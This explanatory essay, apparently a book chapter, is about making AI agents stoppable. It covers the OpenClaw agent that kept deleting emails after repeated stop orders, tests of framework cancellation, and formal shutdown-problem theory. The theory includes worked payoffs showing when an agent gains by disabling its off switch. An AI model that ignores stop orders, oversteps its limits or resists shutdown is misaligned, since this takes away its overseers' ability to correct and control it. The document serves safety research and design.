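When somebody decides to stop an agent, the order has to reach everything the agent has started. The third term in the formula for s is how often it does so when nothing resists. Suppose the engineer wakes at ten past two, sees the old accounts in the log on her phone, and presses "stop". At that moment the model may be writing its next request, a search may be running on the company's server, and the storage provider may be working through a bulk deletion. Two sub-agents started by the agent to share the work may be sorting other folders. The table traces her command outwards from the phone.

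| Where the stop has to work | What can carry on | What ends it |
|---|---|---|
| Phone app or chat window | Everything, if the harness passes the message to the model as ordinary text | A button or phrase that the harness itself recognises |
| Harness | Actions waiting in a queue | Clearing the queue |
| Model call | The answer the model is writing | Discarding the answer |
| Running tool | A command in a separate thread or in the background | Ending that command's own process |
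| Remote service | A job the service has already accepted | A cancellation request to the service |
| Sub-agents and copies | Their own work, perhaps with their own credentials | A stop that reaches each of them |

The model call is the easiest of these to deal with. The model may go on writing for a few seconds after the harness closes the connection, but its tool calls have no effect unless the harness runs them. The bulk deletion is much harder, because the storage provider can finish it without the agent. Revoking the agent's login blocks new requests, but it may not end a job that the provider has already accepted. Before starting the agent, the engineer should find out how to cancel such a job.

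Copies make an agent harder to stop because there can be so many of them. In the break-in at Hugging Face, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were meant to be isolated from one another found a way to communicate, and 700 of them took part in the attack, according to Perez. Stopping any one of them would have left hundreds still running.

### The OpenClaw inbox

In February 2026 Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, was using her phone to instruct an agent that ran in OpenClaw on a Mac mini. The agent had been working well on a small test inbox, so she pointed it at her real one. She asked it to "suggest what you would archive or delete" and added "don't action until I tell you to", but it started deleting emails anyway.

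Willison (2026) reproduced Yue's account and a screenshot of the conversation. At 6:00 p.m. she asked the agent what it was doing. She wrote "Do not do that" at 6:01, "Stop don't do anything" at 6:02 and "STOP OPENCLAW" at 6:03. The agent kept issuing commands to find and delete more emails, one of them with the comment "Keep looping until we clear everything old". Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director* reported that Yue ran to the Mac mini and ended the processes by hand. An AI-generated summary in OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* puts the loss at hundreds of emails.

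According to Yue, her real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, which summarises earlier text, and her instruction was lost in the process. This would explain why the agent deleted emails without asking, but not why it kept going after she told it to stop, because her stop messages were at most a few minutes old. The screenshot doesn't show whether the model read those messages and carried on, or whether they were still waiting for it to finish a step.

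In both cases her messages worked only as soft stops, and ending the processes was a hard stop. She could also have sent a hard stop from her phone, because, as readers quoted by Tom's Hardware pointed out, OpenClaw was programmed to recognise a plain "stop" and end the run without consulting the model. Whether a chat message worked as a soft or hard stop therefore depended on its exact wording.

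The OpenClaw version numbered for 24 February, the day after Willison's post, added "stop openclaw" and "do not do that" to the phrases that end a run, and ignores punctuation after them (OpenClaw, 2026). The release notes don't mention Yue, but the phrases match hers. The current list, in OpenClaw's *Chat commands, aborting tasks, and stopping a run*, has 20 English phrases, including all three of her orders. The phrase still has to be the whole message. "Stop deleting my emails" isn't on the list, so by default the harness would pass it to the model before the model's next turn. A stop button would be safer, because people in a panic don't consult a list of phrases.

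Even a stop that OpenClaw recognises leaves some things running. According to OpenClaw's *Sub-agent concurrency, recovery, and stopping*, typing "/stop" in the chat also cancels the agent's active sub-agents, but one of the abort commands available to other programs does not. Commands that the agent deliberately started in the background also keep running. OpenClaw tells users to ask the agent to end those, so that part of the stop is again a soft one.

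Restarting the program isn't a reliable stop either. Unfinished sub-agents can resume after a restart unless somebody has explicitly stopped them, so some of the work may continue when a person unplugs the computer and later switches it back on. OpenClaw also warns that cleanup may not be complete when a stop is acknowledged. Users can check for sub-agents that failed to stop, because the "/stop" command reports how many stopped and how many didn't.

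### What six frameworks do after a stop

Most companies build their harness from a framework, a kit of ready-made software that includes functions for pausing, cancelling and timing out an agent. Khan (2026), in *Stop Means Stop*, tested whether those functions do what their names suggest. He set out four guarantees that a person using them would expect:

- While the agent waits for approval, none of the actions under control takes effect.
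- An action that a person rejects never happens.
- When the agent resumes after a pause, no action happens twice.
- Once the framework has reported a cancellation or timeout, nothing further takes effect.

Khan tested six open-source frameworks without a language model, so any failure came from the framework or the way a tool ran within it. He wrote very small programs in which a log entry stood for an outside action such as sending an email. For each program, he decided in advance what would count as a failure, then checked when the entry appeared and how often.

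| Framework | Another branch acts during an approval pause | Action repeats on resumption | Action lands after cancellation | Action lands after a timeout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LangGraph | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| LangGraph.js | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Microsoft Agent Framework | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| LlamaIndex Workflows | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| OpenAI Agents SDK | Yes | No | Yes | No |
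| CrewAI | Asks only after acting | Not tested | Yes | Lands before the timeout is reported |

The approval failure arises because agents can do several things at once. Suppose an agent asks permission to delete a folder while a parallel branch of the same step emails every department that the folder is gone. The framework pauses only the branch that asked for permission, so the email goes out even if the engineer refuses the deletion. In Khan's tests, the other branch finished acting before the framework returned control to anyone who could say no, so a quicker answer would not have helped.

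To check that this didn't depend on how he had written his examples, Khan generated 1,000 random LangGraph workflows, each with one approval request. All 577 actions due in the same step as the request, but on another branch, ran during the pause. None of the 363 actions that came after the request on its own branch ran, nor did any of the 331 due on other branches in later steps. The pause therefore takes effect only from the next step onwards.

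The two versions of LangGraph repeat actions because they rerun an interrupted step from the beginning. If the agent pays an invoice and then asks for approval within the same step, it pays the invoice again after the approval. The three frameworks that passed this test keep a record of completed work.

All six frameworks failed to cancel at least some kinds of tool. In the Python frameworks, a tool running in a separate thread kept running after the program had reported the cancellation. Three of those frameworks cancelled cleanly when the tool was written so that Python could interrupt it. LangGraph.js, which runs on JavaScript, failed even then. The same stop button may therefore work for one action and fail for the next, and the person pressing it can't see how each tool was written.

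The frameworks differed most in how they handled timeouts. OpenAI's framework rejects a time limit on a tool it cannot interrupt, which at least warns the developer. LangGraph and Microsoft's framework have no built-in time limit for a run, so Khan imposed one from the surrounding program, which makes their failures weaker evidence about the frameworks themselves. CrewAI reports a timeout only after the action has happened.

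Khan describes all this as a mismatch between what people expect and what they get, and leaves it to the developers to say which cases are bugs. He also tried Temporal, a system for running long jobs reliably that companies might adopt instead. It avoided repeated actions, but the other three problems remained, which is consistent with its documentation. A tool that regularly reported back to Temporal did stop when cancelled.

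### How often the approval failure would occur

The approval failure can occur only when a model requests a risky action and something else in the same turn. On ten tasks that Khan wrote for the purpose, GPT-4o did this in 14% of runs and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 4%. He then ran three tasks that tended to produce the pattern through LangGraph with four live models, 300 times per model. The risky action took place during the pause in 215 of the 1,200 runs: 133 with GPT-4o, 56 with Llama 3.3, 26 with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and none with DeepSeek.

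The 18% figure measures how often these models produce the pattern on tasks chosen to bring it out. Khan's program put the approval request on one branch and the risky action on another, so once a model had produced the pattern, the failure was almost certain to follow, and it did every time.

On more natural tasks, the models mostly avoided it. Khan recorded GPT-4o and Claude on a public set of customer service tasks for a shop and an airline. The models requested at least one action that would need approval in 71 turns, and never requested a harmless lookup in the same turn. They tended to gather information in parallel and then act one step at a time. GPT-4o accounted for 52 of the 71 turns and combined two or more consequential actions in nine of them, while Claude never did.

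The habit also depends on the task. When Khan gave GPT-4o jobs with two independent consequential steps, such as releasing a program and notifying the team, it requested both at once in all 500 runs. Forty-five of the 115 shop tasks and 15 of the 50 airline tasks needed at least two consequential actions. GPT-4o is an old model, and a company can't assume that its successor will have the same habits, or that those habits will stay the same if the harness is changed to encourage parallel work.

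Khan found 13 public reports of related failures, mostly actions repeating after a pause or approval requests getting mixed up. None described an action happening while the user was still deciding. Users may not have noticed this, since an action that happens half a second before a refusal looks much like one that happened earlier for good reason.

### A gate outside the framework

Khan's remedy is SoundGate, a separate program that decides whether each action may go ahead. A short piece of code around every tool sends the gate the name of the run and a key that identifies the action. The gate refuses the action if somebody has cancelled the run or rejected that action, or if it has already let the same action through. If the action needs approval, the gate holds it until a person decides. Otherwise the gate releases the action, and the tool acts only after that.

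After a cancellation, a leftover thread can keep computing indefinitely, but the gate blocks any action it attempts. With the gate in place, no action got through after cancellation in any of the live test's 1,200 runs. The gate also allowed all 20 legitimate changes in 20 ordinary shop tasks, with a typical delay of about a thousandth of a second. Khan designed both the gate and the tests, so it would be useful for someone else to try to get past the gate.

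This works only if every action passes through the gate. If a developer forgets to connect a tool, its actions bypass the gate. Khan enforces the condition by having the operating system block all network traffic from the tools except traffic to the gate. A forgotten tool then fails with an error the first time anyone uses it, which is annoying but safe. The block doesn't cover files that other programs share, so those need separate restrictions.

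The key also has to stay the same when an action repeats, or the gate will treat the repeat as a new action. A key such as "refund for order 4411" stays the same, but one computed from the full text of the request would change if the model worded the request differently the second time, as agents in the *ACRFence* study did after a restore.

The gate cannot recall an action it has released either, so it also works better if the agent deletes files one at a time. If the gate breaks down, every action waits. That is the right way to fail for deletions, but some jobs are dangerous to leave half done.

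### When an abrupt halt does the damage

Suppose an agent is moving a million customer records from an old database to a new one. It copies the records in batches, deleting the originals after each batch, and switches the company's website to the new database at the end. If someone stops the agent at 40%, the website will still be reading the old database, and 400,000 customers will appear to have no account. This is worse for the company than if the agent had finished or never started.

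Databases offer some protection through transactions, which are groups of changes that take effect either completely or not at all. But a transaction normally covers changes within one database, and a migration between two systems takes many transactions, so an abrupt stop can fall between any two of them and leave the migration incomplete.

Machinery engineers have long had to deal with stops that are themselves dangerous. The international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, IEC 60204-1, defines three categories of stop, and each has a rough equivalent for agents.

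| Category | What happens to a machine | Equivalent for an agent |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Power to the moving parts is cut immediately | End the agent's processes and revoke its credentials at once |
| 1 | The machine comes to a controlled halt, then the power is cut | Block new work, finish or undo the current batch, then revoke the credentials |
| 2 | The machine comes to a controlled halt and the power stays on | Finish the current batch and pause, with credentials intact |

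An emergency stop on a machine has to be category 0 or 1. Category 2 resembles a pause that lets the engineer check a doubtful alarm and then resume. It would be a poor choice if the agent might be working against her, because the agent keeps its access. The comparison also makes category 0 seem more effective for agents than it is, because a motor soon comes to rest without power, whereas a bulk deletion may keep running.

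A controlled stop is meant to bring a system to a safe state, in which it can be left alone without doing harm. For a saw, that means the blade is at rest. Perez contrasts an escalator, which anyone can stop with one button, with a process plant, which must be shut down in sequence. Even the escalator can injure its riders if it stops suddenly. The EU's AI Act does not define "safe state", so whoever writes the task specification has to define it for that task.

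In the migration, a safe state is one in which the website can find every record. The agent could reach it by finishing the current batch and switching the website to look in both places. Better still, the company could change the order of the work: copy everything, check the copies, switch the website over, and delete the originals a week later. Then an abrupt stop during the copying would leave duplicates but lose no records. The company would still have to carry across any changes customers made to their details during the copying, but this is a much smaller problem.

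Where a job can't be arranged like that, an ordinary program written in advance should carry out the controlled stop, because it is more dependable than the model whose behaviour caused the alarm. Restate's *a remote control for your agents* describes a commercial version, in which a cancellation reaches the running code as a signal. Before it ends, the code can undo any earlier steps that its developer wrote undo steps for. The harness should also cut the agent off after a set time, even if the controlled stop hasn't finished.

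A controlled stop takes longer, and the agent may do more harm in the meantime. With an average warning of ten minutes, a stop that takes two minutes comes in time in 82% of cases. If bringing the job to a safe state adds five minutes during which the agent can still do the harm, that falls to 50%. For a harm of $50,000 that has a probability p of being on its way, the five minutes cost an average of

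p × (0.82 − 0.50) × $50,000 = p × $16,000

If harm is certain, an abrupt stop is the better choice unless it would do more than $16,000 of damage. If the chance of harm is only 5%, that threshold falls to $800, and a half-finished migration could easily cost more than that, so a controlled stop is better when the alarm is doubtful. The harness can reduce the damage an agent can do during a controlled stop by immediately blocking everything except the steps that finish or undo the current batch.

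### From one tool to a data centre

Whoever runs the agent controls all the stops described so far, but other organisations can also intervene. Feldgoise and colleagues arrange these interventions by level, from the software through which an agent acts down to the hardware it runs on. The party with technical control at each level is often not the company that developed the AI, and it can usually choose between a narrow intervention and a broad one. The table applies this idea to an agent like the engineer's.

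| Level | Who controls it | Example of a stop | Side effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| One tool | The company running the agent | Disable the delete command | The agent keeps running and may find another way |
| The agent | The company running the agent | End its processes | Work may be left half done |
| Credentials | The company or the service that issued them | Revoke the login "cleanup" | Other programs that use the login fail |
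| Access to the model | The model's developer or a cloud company | Block one customer's account | All of that customer's agents stop |
| Network | The company or an internet provider | Block one address | Anything else at that address is cut off |
| Chip | The data centre's operator | Disconnect the chip | Other work on the chip stops |
| Data centre | Its operator, or the electricity supplier | Disconnect the building | Every customer there loses service |

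The best stop is normally the narrowest one that covers everything the agent has started. Feldgoise and colleagues give the example of a company blocking a criminal's address or account to stop them using its commercial model. If an agent has escaped its test environment without its developer's knowledge, several organisations might need to work together to apply several broader measures at once.

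Some companies now sell switches that work at several levels. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) describes one from MuleSoft, part of the software company Salesforce. An operator can halt a single request, a session, an agent or, in an emergency, a whole company account, and the product then blocks the credentials the agent needs. MuleSoft promises that the halt works "even if the agent tries to evade it". That may be true for the credentials MuleSoft manages, but the PocketOS agent used a token it had found in an unrelated file, and a switch that didn't manage that token couldn't have blocked it.

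Anthropic's withdrawal of two models from all users in June 2026 was a blunt model-level stop, but Perez points out that Anthropic restored access more carefully. It first trained a classifier to block the safeguard bypass that had prompted the order, then brought the models back in stages.

Hardware is harder to reach, because an "off" signal may never arrive at a chip that is offline or in an unknown place. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) therefore proposes a chip that works only while it keeps receiving valid licences. Thousands of small circuits spread across the chip would each block essential functions unless they had recently received one. An authority would stop the chip by not renewing its licence. However, a lost connection or a fault at the authority would also stop legitimate work, and the design does not cover chips already in use.

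The same principle is much easier to apply in software. The engineer's harness could use a login that expires every ten minutes unless a program outside the agent's control renews it. She could then stop new deletions by halting the renewals, even if the agent's own computer had stopped responding. The login could take up to ten minutes to expire, so this is a backstop for the ordinary switch.

Officials in the United States could not quickly and legally cut the power to a data centre to stop an AI, according to Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026), in *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*. If the companies involved refused to act, officials would realistically have to go through the courts. They would also have to find out which building the AI was running in, and disconnecting that building from the grid might not be enough. In two recent events, data centres that lost their grid connection kept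 running on backup power.

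## Whether an agent gains by avoiding or causing a stop

A stop that would otherwise halt everything can fail if the agent works against it, and the fourth term in the formula for s covers that possibility. The PocketOS agent found a token in an unrelated file, and an agent with that skill could also find the program that ends its run. Whether it has a reason to interfere with that program depends on its goal.

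Suppose an agent earns one point for every step of a 100-step job, and there is a 30% chance that somebody will stop it halfway. If it leaves the switch alone, it can expect

0.7 × 100 + 0.3 × 50 = 85 points

An agent that disables the switch loses two points but is guaranteed to finish the job, for a total of 98. Disabling the switch avoids an expected loss of 15 points, so an agent that maximizes only its total will do it. It would do so whenever the chance of a stop was above 4%, because at 4% the expected loss from a stop is also two points (0.04 × 50 = 2).

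In general, an agent gains by disabling the switch when the chance of a stop, multiplied by what the agent would lose, exceeds what it gives up to disable the switch. A company can reduce the loss by splitting the job into ten runs of ten steps, so that a stop halfway through a run loses only five points. The expected loss is then 0.3 × 5 = 1.5 points, which is less than the two points the agent would give up, so it leaves the switch alone (provided it cares only about the current run). The company can also make the agent give up more to disable the switch by putting the switch on a computer that the agent can't easily reach.

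### Paying the agent to accept a stop

The company could instead compensate the agent for the points it loses when somebody stops it. But suppose the agent can also cause a stop halfway, again for two points, perhaps by deleting something conspicuous. The table shows what each choice is worth with this compensation.

| Payment for a stop | Leave the switch alone | Disable it | Cause a stop | Best choice |
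|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 85 | 98 | 48 | Disable it |
| 40 | 97 | 98 | 88 | Disable it |
| 50 | 100 | 98 | 98 | Leave it alone |
| 60 | 103 | 98 | 108 | Cause a stop |

The agent leaves the switch alone only if the reward for being stopped is between about 43 and 53. If interfering lost the agent nothing, only a reward of exactly 50 would work, and the agent would then be indifferent between all three choices. A fixed reward also fails if the time of the stop can vary. After 90 steps the agent has only ten points left to earn, so a reward of 50 would give it a strong reason to get itself stopped. The reward would have to match what the agent expects to lose by being stopped at each moment.

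An agent that is exactly compensated for being stopped also has no reason to protect the switch. It would disable the switch if doing so saved a little time on another part of the job.

### Instrumental convergence

Nobody gave the agent in this example a survival instinct. It disables the switch because it can't earn points once it has stopped. A robot built to play good chess should likewise try to keep people from turning it off, as Omohundro (2016) argued in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*. The philosopher Nick Bostrom generalised the idea in 2012 as instrumental convergence, the claim that certain means are useful for a wide range of goals. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, sets out the argument about shutdown in three steps:

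1. For many goals and situations, an agent has a better chance of achieving its goal if it preserves itself.
2. Agents with those goals are therefore likely to try to preserve themselves in those situations.
3. They are therefore likely to avoid shutdown.

The first step is hard to dispute while a job is unfinished, but it has exceptions. Once the engineer's agent has brought the bill below $8,000, it gains nothing by running longer. It also loses little from an earlier stop if it wants the cleanup finished, no matter who does it, and expects another agent to take over.

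The second step also assumes that the agent knows people can stop it and is able to influence whether they do. *The shutdown problem* (Thornley, 2024) gives the counterexample of MuZero, DeepMind's game-playing AI, which almost certainly doesn't know that anyone could shut it down and couldn't prevent it. An agent that can read its own harness's settings may well meet both conditions.

The agent must also have no other goal that outweighs finishing the job. *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013), from Omohundro's website, makes this qualification when it describes the drives as tendencies that agents will act on "unless something explicitly contradicts them". If an agent wants both to cut the bill and to do as the engineer asks, those goals conflict when she presses "stop". Thorstad's main objection is that the argument gives no reason to expect the first goal to outweigh the second.

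In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow tested the thesis by supposing that an agent's desires are chosen at random, and found that rational agents would still lean towards certain choices, including those that preserve their desires and those that leave less to chance. The second tendency doesn't clearly favour resisting a stop, because shutting down immediately removes the uncertainty about whether the job will finish, just as disabling the switch does.

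### What the power-seeking theorems add

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) defines "a wide range of goals" in a way that can be counted. It models the world as a finite set of states, each with a reward, and the agent moves between them by choosing actions. Shutdown is a state the agent can never leave.

Suppose the agent can end up permanently in one of three states: shutdown, place A or place B. The rewards 1, 2 and 3 can be assigned to these states, one to each, in six ways, and shutdown gets the highest reward in two of them. In the other four, an agent that maximises its average reward over an unlimited time avoids shutdown. With 1,000 possible final states, including shutdown, and 1,000 different rewards, shutdown would be best in only one of every 1,000 assignments.

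Turner and colleagues proved a general version. For any set of rewards, at least as many ways of assigning them to outcomes favour avoiding a given final state as favour ending in it. In their Pac-Man example, the game ends when a ghost catches the player. Staying alive leaves thousands of other outcomes open, so most reward assignments favour it, even though most of them look nothing like the game's real scoring.

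The theorem assumes that the agent sees the whole state of the world and behaves optimally. It also counts every assignment of rewards equally, whereas developers choose rewards on purpose and could choose ones that favour stopping on request. Turner and colleagues acknowledge these limits but expect their main conclusions to hold more widely. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, by Turner and Tadepalli, later extended the analysis to agents that don't behave optimally, including ones that learn from experience.

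Even a carefully chosen reward might not be enough, because training could give the agent a different goal that produces the same behaviour. In a 2023 model by Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramár, an agent is equally likely to learn any reward function that leads to the right behaviour in the situations it met during training. In new situations, most of those reward functions can favour avoiding shutdown, for the same reason as before.

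Thorstad finds the equal likelihood implausible. Someone who has never seen an unattended albino snake still knows not to steal one, and trained models also apply what they have learned to new cases. A model that has learned to spare invoices from March will probably spare those from April. He is right that the assumption ignores such learning, so the theorem can't give the probability that a real agent will resist. The theorem still shows that good behaviour in training doesn't determine what an agent will do when it first faces a stop.

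### The off-switch game

The arguments so far treat the agent's goal as settled. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) considers a robot that wants whatever is best for a person but isn't sure what that is. The robot has an action in mind worth U to her, where U may be negative. It can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for her to allow it or switch the robot off. The table shows what she gets in each case.

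| Robot's choice | She would switch it off | She would allow the action |
|---|---|---|
| Act at once | U | U |
| Propose and wait | 0 | U |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 |

The robot acts in her interest, so these are also its own payoffs. If π(U) is the probability that she allows an action worth U, the advantage of waiting over the better of the other two choices is

Δ = E[π(U) × U] − max(E[U], 0)

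where E means the average over everything the robot considers possible.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that Δ is never negative if the human judges perfectly, allowing the action exactly when U is at least zero. Waiting lets her block the action when it is bad and loses nothing when it is good. If the robot thinks both good and bad outcomes are possible, waiting is strictly better than acting or switching itself off. So the robot has no reason to disable the switch or to press it. Payment could achieve this only within a narrow range.

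For example, suppose the action is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −8 with probability 0.4. Acting at once is worth

0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 8 = 2.8

on average. Waiting for a perfect judge is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6, because she blocks every bad case. Now suppose that she makes the wrong decision with probability e, whether the action is good or bad. Waiting is then worth

6(1 − e) − 3.2e = 6 − 9.2e

which is more than 2.8 as long as e is below about 0.35. The robot should therefore wait even for someone who is wrong a third of the time.

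That tolerance shrinks as the robot becomes more confident. If it estimates a 0.95 chance of a good outcome, acting is worth 9.1 and waiting is worth 9.5 − 9.9e, so it should wait only if e is below about 4%. If it is certain that the action is good, any chance of error makes waiting worse. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool. The car has a fairly good estimate of what it should do, and the toddler is a poor judge of its driving, so the toddler should not have an off switch.

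People probably make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues represent this with

π(U) = 1 / (1 + e^−(U/β))

where e is now the mathematical constant 2.718, and a larger β means a more erratic person. With the payoffs of +10 and −8, waiting is worth about 4.7 if β is 5, but only about 2.5 if β is 20, so in the second case the robot should act without asking. If the robot's belief about U follows a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², they show that

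Δ = σ² E[π′(U)] − |μ| P(override)

Here π′ measures how strongly her decision responds to the value of the action, and an override is a decision that goes against the robot's best guess. The first term is the value of the information in her decisions, which grows with the robot's uncertainty. The second term is what the robot would lose if overrides were random.

Too much uncertainty makes an agent less useful. An agent that was unsure about every file in the storage account would ask about all of them, leaving the engineer with about as much work as doing the cleanup herself. In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the robot was most valuable when its uncertainty matched the evidence, and extra uncertainty reduced its value more when it had more actions to choose from.

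*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extended the solution to cover any belief the robot might hold and any pattern of human error. But if the robot can learn about the person's preferences in some other way, it may do best to disable the switch, gather that information, and then decide whether to act. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call this an important limitation. *The Veto Variable* (2026) makes it a condition of the result that the robot has no other way to learn them, along with a sufficiently rational person and a properly uncertain robot.

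*The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) covers cases where each side knows something the other doesn't. For example, the engineer knows where the tax adviser keeps the invoices, and the agent knows what is in the files. Giving either side more information can make the agent defer more or less often, so a more detailed log won't necessarily make the agent more willing to accept the engineer's decisions.

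### Waiting for permission and acting under supervision

In the game, the robot waits for permission, but the engineer's agent acts while people may or may not be watching. The argument for keeping the switch still works, in a weaker form. Suppose the agent starts the same action without asking. If the action is bad, people stop it in time with probability c. If it is good, they stop it by mistake with probability m. A stopped action is worth nothing, so compared with disabling the switch, leaving it in place is worth

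0.4 × 8 × c − 0.6 × 10 × m = 3.2c − 6m

If somebody checks on the agent every 30 minutes, c might be 0.26, as in the earlier timing example. The agent then does better with the switch in place if mistaken stops occur in less than about 14% of good cases. If somebody watches constantly, c rises to 0.82 and the limit rises to about 44%. Better supervision therefore gives a well-meaning agent more reason to leave the switch in place.

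The result also depends on whether the agent gives the harm the same weight as its supervisor does. In the earlier false-alarm example, stopping every time was worthwhile even though only one alarm in 13 was genuine. An agent that weighed the harm against the interruptions as the engineer does would favor being stopped each time, but if it counted only its progress on the job, it would treat all 13 stops as interruptions with no benefit.

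Silence also means different things in the two situations. A robot that waits for permission does nothing until it gets an answer. An agent that acts under supervision may treat the absence of a stop as approval, but six hours of silence are no evidence of what the engineer wants if she is asleep.

### Neth's objection

*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) argues that even an agent that is uncertain about our preferences might not defer to us, partly because it might not value learning about them. The off-switch game closely resembles a proof that free information never makes a decision worse in expectation. That proof assumes an agent that maximises expected utility and is certain to update its beliefs by the rules of probability. An agent that gives extra weight to the worst case can rationally refuse information, because the information might mislead it. Exact updating is also too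 demanding for any computer in general, so a realistic agent can't be certain that it will update correctly.

Neth's second reason is that people send misleading signals. Rob, an AI assistant, is considering an expensive hotel for Alice. It thinks that the booking could be worth anything from −10 to 90 to her, with every value equally likely. Booking without asking is worth 40 on average. If Alice always answers correctly, asking is worth 0.9 × 45 = 40.5, since she accepts in 90% of cases and those are worth 45 on average. If she gives the wrong answer with probability e, asking is worth

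40.5 − 41e

so Rob should book without asking if e is above about 1.2%. Alice might mishear, lie, or deceive herself about what she wants, so an error rate of 1.2% is not far-fetched.

Supervisors of real agents can be much worse judges than Alice. In Anthropic's experiment with paid testers, only 13.6% refused a plainly dangerous command. If the person in the earlier example caught bad actions at that rate, the agent would gain 3.2 × 0.136 = 0.44 by asking her, from the harm she blocked. That gain would disappear if she also refused more than about 7% of good actions. An agent has little reason either to ask or to avoid a person who approves nearly everything.

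One reply to Neth is that Rob is right not to ask, because a slip of the tongue shouldn't overrule an assistant that is confident for good reason. By Rob's estimate, Alice loses very little, since even perfect answers would improve the result by only 0.5. Neth answers that this is reassuring only if Rob's initial beliefs are reasonable. The off-switch game was attractive because the agent would defer when it was wrong, so developers wouldn't have to write down exactly what people want. If deference depends on the agent's initial beliefs, developers have to get those right instead, which may be just as hard.

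Another reply is that an agent might fail to defer only in very rare cases. Neth points out that one failure could be irreversible, and that misleading signals are too common to assume failures will be rare, though he does not show that they will be frequent. His objection defeats the guarantee, but not the weaker claim that uncertainty about what people want gives an agent some reason to accept correction.

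### Thornley's theorems

In 2015, Nate Soares and colleagues showed that agents that maximise expected utility often have an incentive to prevent a shutdown button from being pressed, or to cause it to be pressed. Thornley proves three theorems that cover a wider range of agents, and asks which properties an agent would have to lack before it had no reason to interfere with the button.

In the first theorem, an agent can leave the button alone, try to prevent people from pressing it, or try to get them to press it. Its choice affects only the chance that they press it. The agent meets six conditions:

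- Its preference between two options doesn't depend on what else is available.
- It thinks at least one step ahead.
- It doesn't care whether it has tried to manipulate the button, only about what follows.
- It doesn't care if probability shifts between outcomes that it likes equally.
- If it likes one option at least as much as a second, and the second at least as much as a third, it likes the first at least as much as the third.
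- It prefers a better chance of whatever it prefers.

Such an agent will reliably try to prevent the kill switch from being pressed if it prefers to keep running, and to get it pressed if it prefers to shut down.

This would be harmless if the agent had no preference about the button, but the second theorem shows that a useful agent will often have one. The theorem also requires the agent's preferences to be complete, meaning that for any two outcomes the agent either prefers one or is exactly indifferent. Thornley imagines an agent that discovers facts. Its run can be short or long, and it can find between zero and five facts in either. Between two runs of the same length, it always prefers the one with more facts.

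If the agent is indifferent between a short run with three facts and a long run with five, it must prefer a short run with four facts to that long run. Each short run can therefore tie with only one long run, so at most six of the 36 pairs are ties. In the other 30 or more, the agent has a preference about how long it runs, and often a reason to interfere with the button. The fixed reward for being stopped fails in a similar way, because it balances the two outcomes at only one moment.

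Interfering usually takes time or computing power, which might discourage the agent. In the third theorem, Thornley represents the agent's success at each step by a number, and assumes that the agent cares only about those numbers and when shutdown comes. A patient agent, one willing to give up some success now for more later, will also give up some now to influence whether the button is pressed later, and the more patient it is, the more it will give up. If the fact-finding agent would rather find 101 facts at the second step than 50 at the first, it will forgo the 50 to prevent a shutdown that would keep it from finding the 101.

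The theorems therefore show a trade-off. An agent that barely distinguished between outcomes, or ignored everything beyond its next action, would have little reason to interfere with the button, but it couldn't do the overnight cleanup. That job requires noticing small differences between files and planning hours ahead, and under Thornley's conditions those abilities give an agent more reasons to interfere.

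An agent can avoid the theorems' conclusions only if it violates at least one of their conditions. Training it to dislike manipulating the button would violate the third condition of the first theorem. Thornley doubts this would be reliable, because developers could train against the methods of manipulation they had thought of and still miss others, such as a decoy button or a misleading argument. The dislike might also be too weak when the agent sees an unusually large gain. Another option is to drop the completeness condition, as some proposed designs do by giving agents pairs of outcomes that they don't rank.

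The theorems apply to an agent that behaves as if it had stable preferences. A language model's choices can change with the wording of its instructions, so it may violate several of the theorems' conditions by accident. That would make its response to a stop less predictable, and developers couldn't rely on this inconsistency to protect the switch.

### Thorstad's objections

Thorstad argues that none of this shows how agents will respond when asked to stop. Thornley's first theorem describes what an agent prefers when nobody has asked it for anything. Thorstad's dog would rather eat the disgusting things it picks up on walks, but it drops them when he tells it to, because the request changes its preference.

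A request to stop could change an agent's choice in two ways. First, a person who urgently wants a stop has probably seen something wrong, and an agent that cares about the outcome should take that into account. The off-switch game relies on the same reasoning, so Neth's doubts about misleading signals apply here too. Second, continuing after the request would be disobedience, and an agent that cares about people's wishes won't treat that as equal to continuing when no one has asked it to stop. Such an agent breaks the condition that it doesn't care whether it has manipulated the button.

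This objection is strong if agents care about people's wishes, but Thornley's theorems don't settle whether agents will care. Thorstad accepts that defenders of the argument could assume agents that badly misunderstand human preferences or are indifferent to them, but asks them to support that assumption. Thornley's paper contains part of an answer: nobody can yet verify how general or strong a trained aversion is. Thorstad replies that developers need to train that aversion only if agents would otherwise resist requests to stop, which is the point in dispute.

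He disputes the claim that people couldn't shut down an AI that was about to cause an existential catastrophe, such as human extinction. His other main objection is that an agent might resist a stop during a routine task but accept one when its actions would lead to disaster, because a disaster would ruin most of its goals as well. Evidence that agents resist in general therefore doesn't show that they would resist in the catastrophic cases.

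The objection matters less for ordinary deployments, where an agent that would never knowingly harm humanity can still destroy a company's database. The engineer's agent is deleting what looks like an abandoned archive, and it detects no disaster that would lead it to stop. Her request may be the only sign of a problem it gets, so whether it stops depends on how much weight it gives that request.

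Despite these objections, a stop still prevents an agent from finishing any job that is incomplete, and an agent concerned only with finishing still gains by interfering when that takes little effort. But real agents may have other concerns. Developers train them to follow instructions as well as to finish tasks, and either habit could be stronger. The experiment on snapshots of OpenAI's o3 showed that reinforcement learning without safety training can produce a model that usually puts finishing first when it believes that its grader rewards this.

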